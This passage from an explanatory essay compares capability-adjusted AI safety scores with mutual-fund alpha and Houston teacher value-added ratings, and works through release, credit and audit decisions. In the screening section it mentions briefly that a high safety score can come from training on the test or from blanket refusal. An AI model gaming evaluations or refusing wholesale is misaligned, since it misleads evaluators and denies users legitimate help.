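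Brad Barber, Xing Huang and Terrance Odean reached a similar result in *Which Factors Matter to Investors?* (2016). Investors adjusted for the market's return to some extent, but they tended to reward gains from the size, value and momentum factors as if those gains came from skill. The fund in the first section's example had an alpha of −1% when the baseline included only the market, and −2% when it also included the size factor. Most investors would have reacted to a figure closer to −1%.

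Fund investors may not have calculated any alpha. *What Do Mutual Fund Investors Really Care About?* (Ben-David et al., 2022) found that their money followed the star ratings of the research firm Morningstar more closely than Jensen's alpha. A simple published rating can evidently influence decisions more than a theoretically better measure.

A fund's alpha can also shrink when investors respond to it by adding money. Suppose a manager can earn $10 million a year more than her baseline, however much money she manages. With $100 million, her alpha before fees is 10%. If investors notice and the fund grows to $1 billion, her alpha falls to 1%, and a 1% fee leaves them with no more than the baseline return. In Berk and Richard Green's 2004 model of this effect, a fund's alpha after fees can be zero because investors have already recognised the manager's skill.

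Alpha probably had its greatest influence as an average across funds. Jensen's study and later ones suggested that funds as a group did not earn back their costs, which strengthened the case for buying the whole market. In 1974 the economist Paul Samuelson called for a fund that would do that, and Vanguard opened one to the public in 1976 with about $11 million. By the end of 2023, American index funds held more money than actively managed ones, according to Morningstar.

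This use of alpha did not require identifying skilled managers, because much of the luck averages out across a large group of funds. A simpler argument, which William Sharpe made in 1991, also supported it. All investors together own the market, so active investors as a group must earn the market's return before costs and less than index investors after costs.

### Good scores and bad outcomes

In 2008 the S&P 500 lost about 37%. A fund with a beta of 1 that lost 35% had an alpha of about +2%, and its manager may have deserved praise. But an investor who had put in $100,000 at the start of the year and needed it that December had only $65,000.

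Schools have the same problem. Suppose a child scored two standard deviations below average last year, and the coefficient on prior scores is 0.7. Her predicted score this year is −1.4. If she gets −1.2, she has beaten her prediction by 0.2, which counts in her teacher's favour. But if children need at least −1.0 to follow the textbook, she still can't follow it. The adjusted score is relevant to whether her teacher did well, and the unadjusted score to whether she needs extra help.

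A decision to release an AI model is closer to the question about the child. Take an invented misuse test on which more capable models do worse, as they did on the biosecurity questions, with

expected safety = 100 − 0.5 × capability

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 40 | 80 |
| Safety score | 78 | 65 |
| Expected safety | 80 | 60 |
| Adjusted score | −2 | +5 |
| Harmful requests fulfilled, out of 1,000 | 220 | 350 |

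Model D has the better adjusted score, and its developer may have done more safety work, but it fulfils 130 more harmful requests per 1,000 than Model C. If a developer or regulator accepts at most 250 per 1,000, only C could be released. Under a rule that required a positive adjusted score, only D could be.

The unadjusted safety score is necessary for this decision, but it may not be enough, because a capable model can do more harm each time it fails. Suppose that on a different test, where safety rises with capability, Model E fulfils 100 of 1,000 harmful requests and the less capable Model F fulfils 350. E could score better both before and after adjustment. But if each of E's failures does ten times as much harm as each of F's, E causes almost three times as much harm in total (100 × 10 against 350 × 1). If more people use E, the gap grows. Whoever decides on a release therefore needs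 to know how often the model fails, how bad the failures are and how many people will use it.

Current rules for releasing models use unadjusted results. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework bases decisions on whether a model has reached a High or Critical level of dangerous capability and whether safeguards reduce the risk enough. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Neither the framework nor the Act makes extra allowance for a more capable model.

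Relative standards can still enter in other ways. Under its framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The baseline is then what rivals do rather than what capability predicts, but the problem is similar because a model can be no worse than its competitors and still be too dangerous. That is presumably why the framework also requires that the change not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

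### Decisions that suit an adjusted score

Capability adjustment is better suited to decisions about credit than to decisions about risk. Suppose a developer's new model scores 80 for safety, up from 70, and the developer credits its safety team. If capability rose from 50 to 70, and safety scores rise on average by 0.5 points for each point of capability, then the capability increase predicts the whole 10-point gain. Customers still get a safer model, but the scores aren't evidence that the safety team caused the improvement.

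Uncertainty in the slope limits what such a check can show. With a standard error of 0.2, the predicted gain could plausibly be from about 2 to 18 points, before allowing for noise in the scores. A 10-point gain would neither support nor refute the developer's claim, but a 25-point gain would be hard to explain by capability alone.

A funder choosing between safety methods could also use the adjustment. A method for removing dangerous knowledge might raise a model's score on the misuse test by 5 points but lower its capability by 10. The line for Models C and D predicts that same 5-point gain for any model that loses 10 points of capability. The method may only have made the model worse at everything, and the adjusted score correctly stays the same. The funder would still want the raw results, since an adjusted score can also rise when a method does damage.

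Screening is another reasonable use. An evaluator with limited time could look first at models whose safety scores are much higher or lower than their capability predicts. A surprisingly high score might come from good safety work, training on the test or blanket refusal, and further testing could help distinguish these. A false alarm would waste some staff time, which is less serious than what could happen in Houston, where a wrong score could contribute to a teacher losing her job.

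### Who could check the score?

AI developers usually have the most access to the information behind their scores, unlike the Houston teachers, who had the least. A developer can rerun its own model and inspect the answers, while customers, journalists and rival companies may have to trust the published figure. A developer is in the teachers' position only when an evaluator keeps the test questions or the other models' results private.

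Evaluators have a better reason for secrecy than SAS did, because a published safety test is easier to game. But keeping the test private makes the score harder to verify. An evaluator could compromise by publishing old questions as it replaces them and letting an independent auditor see the current ones.

The adjustment itself needn't be secret. With 20 models and one capability composite, anyone could recalculate every adjusted score in a spreadsheet from the published safety and capability scores. As with Houston's teachers, correcting one model's score could change the others' scores, but refitting the line would take seconds and cost nothing.

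Published scores would let outsiders check the arithmetic, but not whether the developer had submitted the version it sells or whether the evaluator had marked the answers correctly. Checking those things requires access to the model and the marked answers, which an auditor could get under a confidentiality agreement. If a government agency ever blocked a model's release because of its adjusted score, the developer might well demand the same access, for much the same reason as the Houston teachers.
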